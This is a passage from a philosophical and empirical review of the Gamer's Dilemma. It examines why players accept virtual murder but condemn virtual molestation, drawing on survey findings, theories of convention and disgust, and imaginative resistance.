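Poor taste is a better candidate, because people readily accuse each other of it. However, Young (2019), in *An Expressivist Account of the Difference between Poor Taste and Immorality*, considers whether we can consistently call something in poor taste but not immoral, when both imply that people ought not to do it. Young answers that a charge of poor taste concerns how someone treats a morally important matter. A joke at a funeral is in poor taste because a death deserves to be taken seriously. If this is right, a game about molestation is in poor taste because child abuse matters morally. But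 murder matters morally too, so we would still need to explain why playing at murder is not in equally poor taste.

Montefiore and Formosa also mention *suberogatory* acts, which are blameworthy but not impermissible. An example might be refusing to let someone with a single item go ahead of you in a supermarket queue, which you have every right to do but is a bit mean. Classifying virtual molestation as suberogatory would remove the judgement that it is impermissible, which the dilemma requires. But blame is normally a moral response, so anyone who classifies it this way still seems to accept a moral difference between it and virtual murder, only a smaller one than most people think.

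### Taboo, inoculation and squeamishness

Other non-moral explanations would apply to people who have never played *Doom*. In *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, Tillson proposes three that might each explain why a judgement about virtual acts is mistaken.

The *taboo thesis* is that Western societies have conditioned people to react badly to anything connected with paedophilia, including things that are not wrong. Tillson notes that even talking about the subject is more unpleasant than talking about murder. The *inoculation thesis* is that people have seen simulated violence since childhood, so it seems ordinary to them and is therefore hard to see as objectionable. The *squeamishness thesis* is that evolution has left people bad at telling simulation from reality. Tillson compares this to an experiment in which someone looks at a rubber hand in place of their own hidden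 one and reacts to a threat to the rubber hand as if it were real.

The squeamishness thesis cannot explain the dilemma alone, because squeamish people should object to virtual murder as well. It can if it is combined with the inoculation thesis. People would then start out squeamish about both acts, and exposure to violence would remove the feeling only for virtual murder. If either this explanation or the taboo thesis is correct, virtual molestation could be innocent and still seem wrong. But someone who thinks both acts are wrong can use the inoculation thesis alone to explain why virtual murder seems innocent.

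Tillson therefore thinks these explanations lead to an impasse, since each side can explain away the judgement it wants to reject. He tries to get past this impasse with his argument about disrespect. He accepts that virtual murder may still seem innocent to someone his argument convinces, just as an optical illusion persists after one knows it is an illusion.

The inoculation thesis predicts that people who haven't been exposed to simulated murder will think both virtual acts are wrong, and that people with equal exposure to both will accept both. Tillson finds some support in virtual torture, which seems wrong to him and which most people have seldom simulated. But Montefiore and Formosa later claimed that many players accept torture in games. Researchers could not ethically test the second prediction by raising children on games about molestation. They could test the first by comparing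 people who have seen a lot of simulated violence with people who have seen very little, although the two groups would probably differ in other ways, such as age or religion.

Inoculation also differs from the convention that Montefiore and Formosa describe. Seeing many simulated murders would be enough to inoculate someone, whereas the convention grew out of justified killing. If players had only ever had games about murdering innocent people, they would have become just as used to virtual murder according to the inoculation thesis, but Montefiore and Formosa would expect them to accept it less readily.

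### Whether convention can explain similar puzzles

In his 2023 reply to Montefiore and Formosa, Luck welcomed their method of comparing the two acts in games that are otherwise alike, and he agreed that convention probably influences players' judgements. But he argued that a judgement can have more than one source. People in Iran and France probably differ over whether wearing the hijab is permissible, partly because of local custom and partly because of religious convictions and concern for human rights. The influence of custom does not show that the moral considerations are too weak to explain the difference. Players may likewise accept virtual murder partly out of habit and partly because they see, correctly, that it is morally harmless.

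Luck then compared the theory that convention is enough to explain why players accept virtual murder with the theory that morality is enough. The conventional theory has the advantage of removing the dilemma by itself, while the moral theory leaves a moral difference still to be found. But the moral theory may explain more, because similar puzzles arise for acts other than killing. In *The Sims*, players can shut innocent characters in a room without doors for simulated years, and hardly anyone minds, but people would object to a game in which Vikings rape the women of a village. In *Skyrim*, players can steal valuable things from innocent characters, but people would object to a game that let them shout homophobic insults at gay characters. A convention about killing does not explain why players accept false imprisonment or theft. Luck claimed only that the moral theory may do better here,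 not that the conventional theory had been refuted.

Montefiore and Formosa could extend their theory to cover these cases. Players have picked up coins, keys and treasure since the early adventure games, so acceptance could have spread from taking things to stealing them. Locking people up is also sometimes justified, as when the police do it to criminals. Rape and homophobic abuse are never justified, so they have no justified form from which acceptance could have spread. The extended theory fits all of Luck's examples, but it makes the conventions depend on a moral matter, which is whether people can ever justify the act in real life. Montefiore and Formosa accept that virtual molestation lacks a permitted form partly because real molestation is never justified.

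This does not show that the intuitions are right. Murder, like molestation, is never justified, and the permission to kill in self-defence gives no obvious reason why people may play at killing someone innocent. So the conventions could have a partly moral origin and still lead players to a mistaken view of virtual murder.

The extended theory has more trouble outside games. Television audiences make the same distinction, as in Luck's example of *Midsomer Murders*, which *Space Invaders* can hardly explain. Detective stories also don't make murder acceptable by presenting it as justified killing, since the plot depends on the killing being a crime. Montefiore and Formosa could say that detective fiction has its own convention, but it would be a striking coincidence if each medium developed a separate convention and nearly all of them permitted murder and excluded molestation. A general explanation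 such as Tillson's taboo would fit better, and so would a moral difference between the acts.

### What shared attitudes can establish

Young could agree with Montefiore and Formosa on all of this psychology and still disagree with them about the dilemma. Suppose people accept virtual murder because they grew up with shooting games and reject virtual molestation because it disgusts them. Montefiore and Formosa would treat this as a *debunking explanation*, which explains why people hold a belief without giving any reason to think it true. Young argued in 2024 that disgust can be one of the many reasons that together create a norm. Because the norm concerns what people may do, Young considers it a moral norm, wherever the reasons came from.

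Young's reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to say which norms are not moral. In many places people disapprove of chewing with one's mouth open, because they find it disgusting, think it inconsiderate or were brought up not to do it. This norm also concerns what people may do and rests on several reasons, yet few people would call a noisy eater immoral. Montefiore and Formosa's position requires that almost everyone could disapprove of an act and be mistaken in thinking it wrong. A moral realist can easily accept that. If Young is right that moral norms consist of shared disapproval, it is much harder to explain what the mistake would be. Young does not argue in the 2024 paper that moral norms consist of this. Ostritsch and Ulbricht had objected in 2021 that moral disagreement does not show that there are no objective moral facts. Young agreed, replying that the theory only describes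 what follows if there are none.

If asked, many people who condemn virtual molestation would probably say it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it, as they would say of real molestation but not of bad table manners. This answer conflicts with Young's theory, which implies that the act would become permissible once the disapproval was gone, and with Montefiore and Formosa's, which implies that it may never have been wrong.

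The theories also lead to different verdicts on Cora. Young thinks she should change her attitude or persuade everyone else to change theirs. If Montefiore and Formosa are right, other people can find her choice distasteful and refuse to play the game themselves, but they have no moral complaint against her. A shop could still decline to stock the game if its customers found it revolting. It is less clear whether a government could ban it on those grounds. In 2024, Luck considered what else would follow if the intuitions are not moral.

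## What surveys found about people's judgments

Young disagrees with Montefiore and Formosa about what shared disapproval can establish, but all three think people object more to virtual molestation than to virtual murder. Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues were the first to test this with a survey, in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (2024).

One survey asked participants to reflect on imaginary video games covering all eight combinations of act (murder or molestation), victim (adult or child) and realism of the virtual environment (high or low). Unlike Luck's original comparison, the survey therefore separated the victim's age from the act.

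Participants judged murder and molestation significantly differently, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. In most conditions, their judgments did not differ significantly between adult and child victims. This is some evidence against answers to the dilemma that depend on something special about children, such as their innocence or the wrong of singling them out. It fits Montefiore and Formosa's suggestion that people are reacting to sexual violence in general. But a non-significant result does not show that age is irrelevant. If participants rated the molestation of an adult close to the bottom of the scale, they had little room to rate the molestation of a child lower.

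Realism made a significant difference in most conditions, and Montefiore and Formosa think this gives some support to views like those of Ali and Ramirez. But the survey compared only two degrees of realism, so it cannot show at what point people start to object to each act on a scale like the ten-level game's. Participants' experience of games, weekly hours of play and integrity also made a difference to the results, but their gender did not.

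### Strong and weak dilemmas

Hemmingsen reports that participants, on average, rated both virtual murder and virtual molestation as morally unacceptable, and molestation as more so. Hemmingsen therefore distinguishes two forms of the dilemma. In the *strong* form, people think virtual murder is acceptable and virtual molestation is not. In the *weak* form, they think only that virtual murder is more acceptable than virtual molestation. Hemmingsen takes the survey to count against the strong form but not the weak one.

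Someone who holds the strong pair of judgements faces Luck's original problem. Someone who holds only the weak pair has given up the first of Luck's three claims and agrees with Tillson that virtual murder is wrong. They still have to explain why virtual molestation is worse, which is puzzling if real murder is at least as bad as real molestation. But this may be easier than solving Luck's original problem, because a fairly minor consideration could make one wrong act somewhat worse than another. Levy's point about harm to women seemed too minor to explain why virtual molestation is wrong at all, but it might be enough to explain why it is worse than virtual murder.

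The dilemma concerns judgements that one person holds together, and averages across people can hide these. Suppose, using invented figures, that people rate each virtual act from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable), with 4 as the midpoint. Of every 100 people, 40 rate murder 6 and molestation 2, and the other 60 rate both acts 1. The averages are 3.0 for murder and 1.4 for molestation, so both acts look unacceptable, even though 40 people judge murder acceptable and molestation unacceptable.

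Averages can also suggest the strong dilemma when nobody holds it. If half the people give murder 7 and molestation 5, and the other half give them 3 and 1, the averages are 5 and 3. Because averages can mislead in either direction, the survey's averages do not rule out that many individuals hold the strong form. Luck also addressed his challenge to players in particular, and the survey found that experience of games affects the answers.

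### The same scene in four media

Montefiore and colleagues designed their 2024 survey to test whether the difference extends beyond games, as their Paradox of Fictionally Going Too Far implies. They used the online service Prolific to recruit 687 people in the United States, matching the country's distribution of age, sex and ethnicity. After removing five who failed both attention checks, they had 682 participants with an average age of about 46.

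Each participant read one of eight short descriptions, or *vignettes*, in which a character called Casey either murders or sexually assaults an adult stranger, so the survey did not ask about child molestation. The scene came from a video game, a film, a novel or a choose-your-own-adventure book. The participant makes Casey do it in the game and the choose-your-own-adventure book, but only watches or reads about it in the film and the novel. The wording was otherwise nearly identical, and between 83 and 87 people read each version.

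The researchers told participants to judge the fictional act, not its real equivalent. Participants then rated how morally acceptable it was for them to have made Casey do it, or to have watched or read about it, on the same 1 to 7 scale as in the invented example. The table shows the average ratings. Its last column shows *partial eta squared*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in ratings a feature explains after setting aside what the other features explain.

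| Feature | Higher average | Lower average | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Murder, 4.14 | Sexual assault, 2.90 | 0.12 |
| Control | Film or novel, 4.30 | Game or choose-your-own-adventure book, 2.74 | 0.18 |
| Medium | Written, 3.66 | Audio-visual, 3.39 | 0.01 |

On average, people rated murder as more acceptable than sexual assault in all four media. The gap of 1.24 points is substantial, but individual ratings varied widely. If the ratings followed a bell curve, then about two times in three, a random person who judged a murder would give a higher rating than a random person who judged an assault.

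Control affected participants' judgments even more than the act did. Ali had defended a player's choice of crime by comparing it with choosing an ending in a book, but participants apparently objected to choosing. They rated the choose-your-own-adventure book about as harshly as the video game, and both much more harshly than the novel. Some even held themselves responsible when the act was in a film, because they could have stopped watching. One wrote, "I could have fast forwarded past it". Ali therefore cannot rely on common opinion about such books, though this does not refute his argument, which was about what is permissible rather than what people think.

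Participants found the novel more acceptable than the film when they did not control the scene. Pictures and sound made no detectable difference between the two interactive media. So presenting an act in writing does not seem to make it more acceptable once the reader has chosen it. This is some evidence about the text game that Cora and Greg played, though the survey's book had "highly realistic language and descriptions" and the text game had one flat sentence.

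The researchers report no interaction between act and control in these ratings, which suggests that the two effects are roughly additive. Adding them gives averages of about 4.9 for murder and 3.7 for sexual assault in a film or novel, and about 3.4 and 2.1 in a game or choose-your-own-adventure book. Both acts fall below the midpoint in the interactive media, as in the earlier survey, but on opposite sides of it in films and novels. So the strong dilemma, which philosophers found in games, may describe the average person's view of films and novels better than their view of games.

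Ramirez asked for evidence that the intuitions still conflict when both acts are equally realistic, and the vignettes come close to providing it. The murder and the assault had the same setting, realism and controls, and both were close-up attacks on an adult who begged Casey to stop. Participants still judged the murder more acceptable. Ramirez could reply that people who read matching descriptions may not imagine matching experiences, and the survey did not measure how real each scene felt.

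### Acts in general and the reasons people gave

Everyone also answered eight general questions about murder and sexual assault in each of the four media. Murder averaged 4.47 and sexual assault 3.76. The gap was about 0.84 points in interactive media and about 0.58 in films and novels. People therefore judge the acts differently even when they have no control over events, though control may widen the gap. Participants also rated sexual assault as less acceptable in audio-visual media than in writing, but their ratings of murder showed no detectable difference. This fits the suggestion that written descriptions are less confronting than pictures, at least for sexual violence.

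These averages imply a rating of about 3.8 for murder in an interactive medium, compared with about 3.4 for Casey's. People may have pictured milder killings than Casey's, which the vignettes called "shocking and gruesome". If so, the figures for Casey understate how acceptable people find an ordinary killing in *Grand Theft Auto*.

The researchers also asked participants to explain their ratings, and sorted the answers into themes. Overall, 44 percent of the reasons were in favour and 44 percent against. For murder, 55 percent were in favour and 34 percent against, while for sexual assault, 33 percent were in favour and 53 percent against. The most common defence was that it was only fiction, at 18 percent, followed by the absence of any real victim or effect, at 9 percent.

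The objections were more varied. Seven percent were simply that the act was immoral or felt wrong. Six percent concerned enjoying, endorsing or wanting the act, and another 6 percent concerned causing it. Disgust accounted for 4 percent, as did the worry that such fiction makes the real act seem normal. Participants had come up with rough versions of several philosophers' theories. One gave a reason that Bartel might also give: "Choosing to have a character sexually assault someone is a reflection of yourself".

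These answers fit Young's view that many different reasons support the disapproval better than they fit the search for a single reason. However, the percentages combine objections to murder and to assault, so they do not show which reasons make people judge assault more harshly. None of the listed themes was about harm to women, which Levy and Bartel had made central. That might be because the vignettes did not give the victim's sex. A scene with a female victim would test their explanation more fairly.

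Many objectors could say little more than that the act was wrong or disgusting, so the researchers suggest that some of them may show *moral dumbfounding*, keeping a moral judgement without being able to support it. But people typing a short answer in an online survey have little incentive to work out a theory, and philosophers still disagree after debating the problem since 2009.

### Whether experience with games explains the difference

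People with more experience of video games rated fictional wrongs as more acceptable, but the correlation was small (0.16), and experience of games accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the ratings. Experience of films, novels or choose-your-own-adventure books made no significant difference.

This seems to give only general support to the theories that people accept virtual murder because they are familiar with it. Tillson's inoculation thesis and Montefiore and Formosa's convention both imply that playing ordinary games should make people more tolerant of virtual murder in particular. The researchers report that experienced players were more tolerant across all the scenarios, including sexual assault and scenes from novels. Perhaps these players had accepted the defence that it's only a game and applied it to everything.

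The better test is whether the gap between murder and assault grows with gaming experience. If it does not, inoculation by games cannot be the main explanation. Both surveys measured experience and could in principle test this, but the 2024 paper reports only that people with more experience gave higher ratings overall. Even a growing gap would not show whether games change people's views or attract people who already hold them.

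### Why fiction excuses some wrongs more than others

Psychologists had already found that people excuse some acts more than others when they are fictional. In *Imagining wrong*, Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017) compared *harm violations*, which hurt another person or violate their rights, with *purity violations*, which break norms about the body without hurting anyone else (for example, consensual sex between an adult brother and sister). They predicted a *fictive pass asymmetry*, in which moving an act from real life into fiction would reduce condemnation of harm more than condemnation of impurity.

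Researchers ran five experiments, first with psychology students in England and then with people in the United States recruited online. Participants read about someone who did something in real life, imagined doing it, watched it in a film or, in some experiments, did it in a video game. The vignettes included one about harm, in which a man shouts at his girlfriend for not putting on make-up before a date, and one about purity, in which a man has sex with a dead chicken.

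In the third experiment, 321 participants rated the wrongness of real harms at 5.01 out of 7 on average, and that of real purity violations at 4.01. When the acts were fictional, the average for purity violations fell only to 3.49, while the average for harms fell much further. In the fifth experiment, with 484 participants, fictional harms averaged close to 2 and fictional purity violations close to the midpoint. When the psychologists combined the last three experiments, they found the asymmetry for imagination, films and video games.

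In Rottman and Young's (2019) summary, people judge someone who imagines an impure act to be nearly as bad as someone who really does it. But the real impure acts got only middling ratings, whereas child molestation is one of the worst things a person can do. If fiction hardly reduced its wrongness, people would think a player who molests a virtual child is nearly as bad as a real abuser, and few people seem to think that.

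The result also does not apply straightforwardly to the dilemma, because molestation is both harmful and impure, and Sabo and Giner-Sorolla deliberately chose acts that were clearly one or the other. Their experiments therefore did not test whether fiction removes the harm from molestation and leaves the impurity, while it removes almost everything wrong with murder. That pattern would explain the two intuitions well. Most of the experiments also did not find that people condemned fictional impurity more than fictional harm. They mainly showed that people judged harm to be worse than impurity in real life, and that this gap shrank or disappeared in fiction.

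### Character, desire and disgust

The fourth experiment, with 348 participants, examined possible reasons for the asymmetry. Participants took an interest in impure fiction as a sign of bad character and thought it would make that character worse. Statistically, these two beliefs accounted for the judgements about impurity but not fully for those about harm. This evidence is limited because ratings of the act and ratings of the person were often hard to distinguish, with a correlation of 0.77 in the third experiment. People who have just called an act wrong may call the person bad to be consistent.

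In the fifth experiment, participants also judged whether the person wanted to do the act in real life. They attributed slightly more desire to people in the purity vignettes, but they did so for real acts as well as fictional ones, and the difference did not explain the asymmetry. This counts against the idea that people object to virtual molestation chiefly because they assume the player has a surrogate fantasy. Again, though, the experiment was about strange but harmless sexual behaviour. People might think differently about someone who chooses to play at abusing a child, because they have more reason to worry about what that person wants.

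Participants' anger at harmful acts dropped sharply when the acts were fictional, while their disgust dropped by about the same modest amount for both kinds of act. Someone watching a fictional crime has no injured victim to be angry about but can still find the person who enjoys it disgusting. Coghlan and Cox had argued that disgust can be an appropriate response to a fictional act when remorse cannot. The experiments show only that people feel disgust, not whether it is appropriate.

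Sabo and Giner-Sorolla also mention the 2005 scandal over *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Players found a hidden game in its code in which the characters have consensual sex, fully clothed and badly animated. Most major shops eventually stopped selling *San Andreas*, although they had accepted its killings and drug dealing. Consensual sex is not worse than murder, so something other than the gravity of the real act must explain the reaction. One possible explanation is a concern with purity. Another is that parents worried about children seeing the scene, which gives no reason to blame an adult for playing it.

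### The typical images of the two acts

According to Hemmingsen, Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen used this research in 2020 to explain the dilemma, arguing that "virtual murder" and "virtual paedophilia" call up different typical images and that people judge these images. Unlike the typical image of murder, that of molestation involves an immoral desire and a purity violation, and it shows a powerful adult physically attacking a powerless child.

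The point about desire is partly about wording, because "paedophilia" is the name of a desire, while murder is an act that a person can commit for money, for revenge or to get rid of a witness. Luck's original wording could therefore have biased the comparison. That wording cannot explain the 2024 result, because the survey asked about "sexual assault", but participants may still have assumed that Casey's assault was sexually motivated.

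Kjeldgaard-Christiansen illustrated the rest of the account with Luck's version of *Counter-Strike*, in which players either shoot civilians from a distance or molest children. If the killers instead had to seize children and stab them, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen expected people to find this much more objectionable than the shooting, which would make the killing and molestation modes seem more alike. The prediction is probably right about close contact, since people tend to judge personal harm more harshly. The effect of the victim's age is less certain, because the first survey found no significant effect of age in most conditions.

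In the 2024 survey, both acts were close and physical and both victims were adults, but the gap in judgments remained. The relation between perpetrator and victim can therefore explain at most part of it. Desire and impurity could still explain it, and it would be hard to remove either from a description of sexual assault without describing a different act.

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen also thought that the explanation might help to justify the intuitions. Most people find virtual molestation repellent, so someone who chooses to play it probably does so because of its content. But that argument concerns what a typical player wants, and it has the same problem with Cora as the other accounts of motive. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen was more sceptical about purity itself, since it seems arbitrary to trust gut feelings more about fiction than about real life.

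### Vignettes, scales and samples

Vignettes let researchers change one word and keep everything else the same, but participants fill in whatever the text leaves out. Montefiore and colleagues gave Casey no reason for the attack and the participant no reason for choosing it. Readers may have imagined an angry killer but a lustful attacker, or a player who wanted to win in one case and to indulge a fantasy in the other. Some asked for more information, and 3 percent of the answers were that it depended on the plot and context. Neither of the two surveys about the dilemma varied the player's motive. Having half the participants read about someone curious like Cora, and half about someone like Greg, would test the accounts of motive directly. If the gap between murder and molestation disappeared when the player was curious in both cases, motive would explain much of it.

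It is also hard to get people to judge the fiction rather than the real act. In 6 percent of the answers to the 2024 survey, participants objected to murder or rape itself despite the researchers' instruction, and one wrote only that "Murder is just wrong". These participants may have given a low rating without seeing anything wrong with playing.

The rating of moral acceptability came from a single question, so it is hard to interpret. A 3 might mean that the act is wrong, that it is permissible but in poor taste, or that the participant dislikes the subject and has no other way to say so. Philosophers argue about these distinctions. To test Montefiore and Formosa's suggestion that people mistake distaste for wrongness, a survey would have to ask about both, and about whether other people should be free to play. More questions might not solve the problem, however. In their second experiment,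 Sabo and Giner-Sorolla separately measured anger, disgust, and judgments of the act and the person's character, but the answers were so similar that they had to combine them into one score for negativity.

A sample that matches the United States in age, sex and ethnicity is better than a class of students, but it can still differ from the country in other ways, such as how religious people are. It also provides little evidence about players in other countries. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla note that Scandinavian film ratings put relatively more weight on violence, and less on sex, than American ones do. If people's judgements follow the same pattern, the gap between how they judge virtual murder and virtual sexual assault might be smaller in Sweden than in the United States. Montefiore and colleagues recommend repeating their survey with representative samples from other nations.

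## Limits on what players will imagine, from 2019

The surveys asked people to judge a scene after imagining it. But people are sometimes unwilling to imagine a scene at all, even though they know it isn't real, which philosophers call *imaginative resistance*. Since 2019, several philosophers have used it to explain why players who happily run over pedestrians in a game would not play one about child molestation.

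### Stories that readers will not go along with

In the standard example, from the philosopher Kendall Walton, readers are told that a woman called Giselda killed her baby and that she did the right thing because the baby was a girl. Readers who accept talking mice and flying cars imagine the killing but not that it was right. They become aware of a narrator with repulsive opinions and want to reply, "That's what you think". In *Imaginative Resistance*, an encyclopedia entry revised in 2024, Tuna distinguishes theories on which readers *can't* imagine that such a killing was right from theories on which they *won't*.

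Walton favours "can't". He suspects that people cannot make sense of a story that changes which facts make an act right or wrong. An author can still change the facts themselves. Kathleen Stock, another philosopher, suggests that the claim about Giselda would make more sense if every girl in her town faced a life of terrible slavery.

Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argued that readers in such cases won't imagine what they are told, rather than that they can't. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and claimed that readers can imagine this if they attend to different parts of the story at different times. She therefore doubted that impossibility stops them in Giselda's case. She argued that readers of realistic fiction bring beliefs about the world to a story and also take beliefs from it. They assume that a hospital drama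 obeys the laws of physics, and they may come away believing what they heard in it about thyroid disease. Giselda's story seems meant to leave them with a view about girls that they do not want. Gendler thinks supposing something for the sake of argument carries less of this risk, because imagining involves a kind of participation that supposing does not.

Neither theory applies directly to the dilemma. Readers of Giselda's story are meant to accept a moral claim, whereas players of a game about molestation may only have to make something happen. Readers of *Lolita* imagine the narrator's crimes without approving of them, and the flat sentence in the text game contains no claim about right and wrong. To explain the dilemma, a philosopher has to find something else in the game that players would refuse to imagine.

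### Reasons that a player can understand

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2019), in *Players, Characters, and the Gamer's Dilemma*, attribute the difference between virtual murder and virtual molestation to the character's reasons. They first reject the common assumption that a player in some sense does what the character does. They think a player is more like an author who controls a single character and is also the audience for the result. A player who says "I beat Galactus" means "my character beat Galactus".

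Authors usually try to make their characters *intelligible*, so that an audience can recognise a reason for the characters' actions. In a racing game this happens automatically, because a driver who goes as fast as possible obviously wants to win. A character who eats coins is harder to understand, although the player is clearly trying to score points.

People can often understand why a murderer kills, because most people recognise rage, fear, greed and revenge as reasons for acting. Most people also know sexual desire, but their own experience of it makes it hard to see how it could be a response to a child. Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare this with a man who says he beats his wife because he loves her. Most people's experience of love makes it hard to see how beating someone could express it.

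A person may also *want* not to find sexual desire for a child intelligible, and may regard this as an important part of who they are, morally and sexually. Playing a character who acts on that desire would often require them to make sense of it, which gives them a reason not to play. That reason wouldn't apply to playing the police officer who hunts the character. This person won't play because they want to be someone who can't understand the desire, so the proposal combines "can't" and "won't".

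Bourne and Caddick Bourne also worry about what players contribute from their own minds. A player's hesitation over what the character should do can represent the character's hesitation. In a gunfight, the pace of the game is enough to make the player feel panic and excitement, which can represent the character's. It is less clear how playing could produce anything to represent an abuser's desire. Players might fear having to feel aroused, or might not know what playing would require of them. This could explain why people connect virtual molestation with pornography, as Bartel did.

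The account improves on Ali's treatment of his imaginary *God of War* scene, in which Kratos molests a child to punish an enemy. Ali thought the story excused the player. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the story gives Kratos a different motive, so the player only has to understand the wish to punish. But the thief in Luck's Crown Jewels game also has an understandable motive, and many people would probably still object to that game.

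The pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto* are harder for the account to explain. Bourne and Caddick Bourne allow that someone might want not to understand a murderer whose only reason was "I didn't like his face". A player who runs over pedestrians often gives the character an even weaker reason, yet few players mind. Presumably they aren't thinking about the character's reasons, but Cora didn't have to think about them either when she chose the flat sentence.

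Perhaps not everyone should want to find an abuser unintelligible, either. A therapist who treats offenders may need to understand them, and people don't think worse of the therapist for trying. Bourne and Caddick Bourne similarly accept that a game might be worth playing because it made players reflect on what they can and cannot understand, just as *Lolita* is worth reading for that reason.

### Refusing to play

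Rouillé (2024), in *Ludic resistance*, keeps the close connection between player and character but stops looking for a moral difference between the acts. He grants for the sake of argument that "it's only a game" and "no victim, no crime" excuse both acts, which would make it strictly false that virtual molestation is impermissible. On his account, people who call it impermissible are really expressing *ludic resistance*, an unwillingness to play. This is meant to reconcile the two intuitions, because a person can consistently think that both acts are permissible and refuse to perform one of them.

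Rouillé classifies this as "won't", since a game like *RapeLay* is easy enough to play. A reader of Giselda's story can blame the narrator for its moral outlook and keep reading, but a player who has made a character molest a child has no one else to blame and can distance themselves from the act only by stopping the game.

Rouillé draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks games give players a temporary *agency*, a set of aims and abilities they adopt while playing. The player also lends the character the ability to choose, and the character becomes an extension of the player, as a racket does in tennis. Rouillé therefore expects no resistance when the player merely sees another character commit the crime, unless the player's character turns out to be an accomplice. He expects less resistance when the player's own character commits it in a scene the player cannot control.

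Players lend their agency to virtual murderers too, so Rouillé also appeals to domination to explain the difference. He thinks players resist when the real crime depends on one group being subordinate to another, as child abuse and attacks on gay people do. Murder, in his view, routinely happens between equals. He tests this idea on *Hatred* (2015), a game about a man who sets out to kill as many people as possible. The game was very controversial, but Rouillé expects it to provoke less resistance than *RapeLay* because its killer hates everybody. He thinks players would very likely resist the game if the killer killed only children.

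The way a game presents domination can also weaken resistance. Rouillé cites the philosopher Mari Mikkola, who compares *RapeLay* with *Boob Wars*, a crude and silly game that also relies on a fantasy of rape. Mikkola thinks people would probably judge someone who enjoys *Boob Wars* less harshly than someone who enjoys *RapeLay*. Rouillé suggests that the character is so grotesque that players don't feel they are putting much of themselves into it.

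A reviewer of Rouillé's paper objected that many players feel this resistance without having heard of the feminist theories of subordination he relies on. Rouillé answered that people can respond to subordination without a theory about it. That seems right, but his proposal resembles Luck's appeal to oppression, and the conquests in *Civilization* are as much a problem for it as for Luck's.

The 2024 survey of four media gives Rouillé mixed support. Participants objected strongly to controlling Casey, which fits the idea that players lend a character their agency. But if people especially dislike lending it to someone who dominates others, control should have made more difference to the assault than to the murder, and the researchers found no sign of this. The answers to the general questions fit Rouillé's view slightly better, because the gap between the acts in those answers was somewhat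 wider for interactive media.

Rouillé thinks *RapeLay* is wrong because it makes rape fun. If murder games lack this fault, he seems to have found the moral difference that he had agreed not to rely on. He thinks people should direct most of their indignation at the game's design, so he could reply that the fault lies there and that the players' acts remain morally alike. This reply is consistent, but it means that someone who plays *RapeLay* for fun does nothing wrong, which most people who object to the game would deny.

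Rouillé is also unsure whether virtual murder is innocent. He suggests that later generations may regard our acceptance of it as we regard the Roman acceptance of slavery. If they are right, players ought to feel more resistance to virtual murder than they do.

### Imagining oneself as the doer

In 2025, Yee applied imaginative resistance to imagining oneself as the person who commits the act. Philosophers call this imagining *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". You can imagine a bank robbery in detail without imagining that you are the robber. Similarly, someone who can read about a child molester might still refuse to imagine being one.

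Yee calls the result both descriptive and philosophical. Hemmingsen uses "descriptive" for looking for the causes of intuitions and "philosophical" for using them as evidence about what is right. An account of resistance might be called both, because it gives a possible cause of the intuitions and also raises philosophical questions about what it is to imagine oneself as the doer and whether playing a game requires it. A survey of people's reactions could not settle those questions.

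Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that a player, like an author, need not imagine being the character. They were responding to Jon Robson and Aaron Meskin, who hold that what a player makes a character do becomes true of the player in the fiction. Each description seems to fit some players. Someone wearing a headset and swinging a virtual sword may well imagine being the swordsman, while someone moving a coloured square around a screen probably doesn't imagine being the square.

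Imagining oneself as an abuser might have a lasting effect, which is one reason to avoid it. Fisher (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw a photograph of a professor and wrote about a day in the professor's life. Those who wrote from the professor's point of view later rated themselves as more intelligent and analytical. They also did better on an analytical task than people who had taken a cheerleader's point of view. But such effects have often been hard to reproduce, and temporarily feeling more intelligent is very different from acquiring a desire to hurt someone.

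The same worry should apply to imagining oneself as a murderer, but people seem fairly willing to identify with a fictional murderer. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* compared people who thought a video was real with people who thought it was fiction. The second group identified more strongly with the murderer in it but approved of the crime no more than the first. They also considered it more acceptable to identify with a fictional murderer than with a real one. The experiment did not include a child molester. If people were equally willing to identify with one in fiction, it would be hard to explain the dilemma in terms of imagining oneself as the doer.

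### Whether unwillingness shows that playing is wrong

Many parents cannot bear to imagine their child's funeral, but imagining it is not wrong. So a person's unwillingness to imagine something does not by itself show that imagining it is wrong. We also have to know why the person is unwilling.

Gendler's reason would matter morally if playing tended to give people a worse outlook. That claim about the effects of games needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that fantasy strengthens a desire. Bourne and Caddick Bourne's reason is more like the one Coghlan gives the committed teacher. It is a good reason for someone who cares about not understanding an abuser, but it does not obviously apply to anyone else. Some people may have a similar reason to avoid certain murder games.

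People will often refuse to imagine the act simply because they already think it is wrong to play at it. Their refusal then cannot support that judgement, because the judgement caused it. Rouillé instead treats the resistance as the source of the judgement. A 2024 proposal by Adam Green, which Tuna describes, makes his view somewhat more plausible. Green thinks that when a community regards something as indefensible, its members stop weighing reasons and reaffirm that it is off limits, even in fiction. He connects this with moral dumbfounding, which the researchers behind the 2024 survey suspected in some of their participants. If Green is right, resistance to virtual molestation shows that a community has placed it off limits, but not whether the community was right to do so.

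When people have to imagine that something immoral is acceptable, they seldom refuse outright. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological research, describes participants who tried to think of circumstances that would justify mistreating a Muslim passenger. Some supposed that the passenger had been rude, so the mistreatment had nothing to do with religion, and others supposed that the passenger had been threatening people. They rarely imagined a world with different moral norms.

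This suggests another explanation of the two intuitions. Players who feel uneasy about a virtual murder can reinterpret it as a justified killing, for instance by imagining that the victim had a gun, while players who feel uneasy about virtual molestation can only stop. Like the convention that Montefiore and Formosa describe, this would at most explain why people feel differently about the acts. Players who run over a pedestrian could invent an excuse for the character, but they usually don't.

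### Players who feel no resistance

As Tuna explains the philosopher Gregory Currie's theory of resistance, accepting that Giselda did right would involve imagining a desire for baby girls to die. Currie thinks people can imagine such a desire only if they already have it, and readers resist because they don't. The theory implies that a player who imagines wanting to molest a child, and feels no resistance, must already want to.

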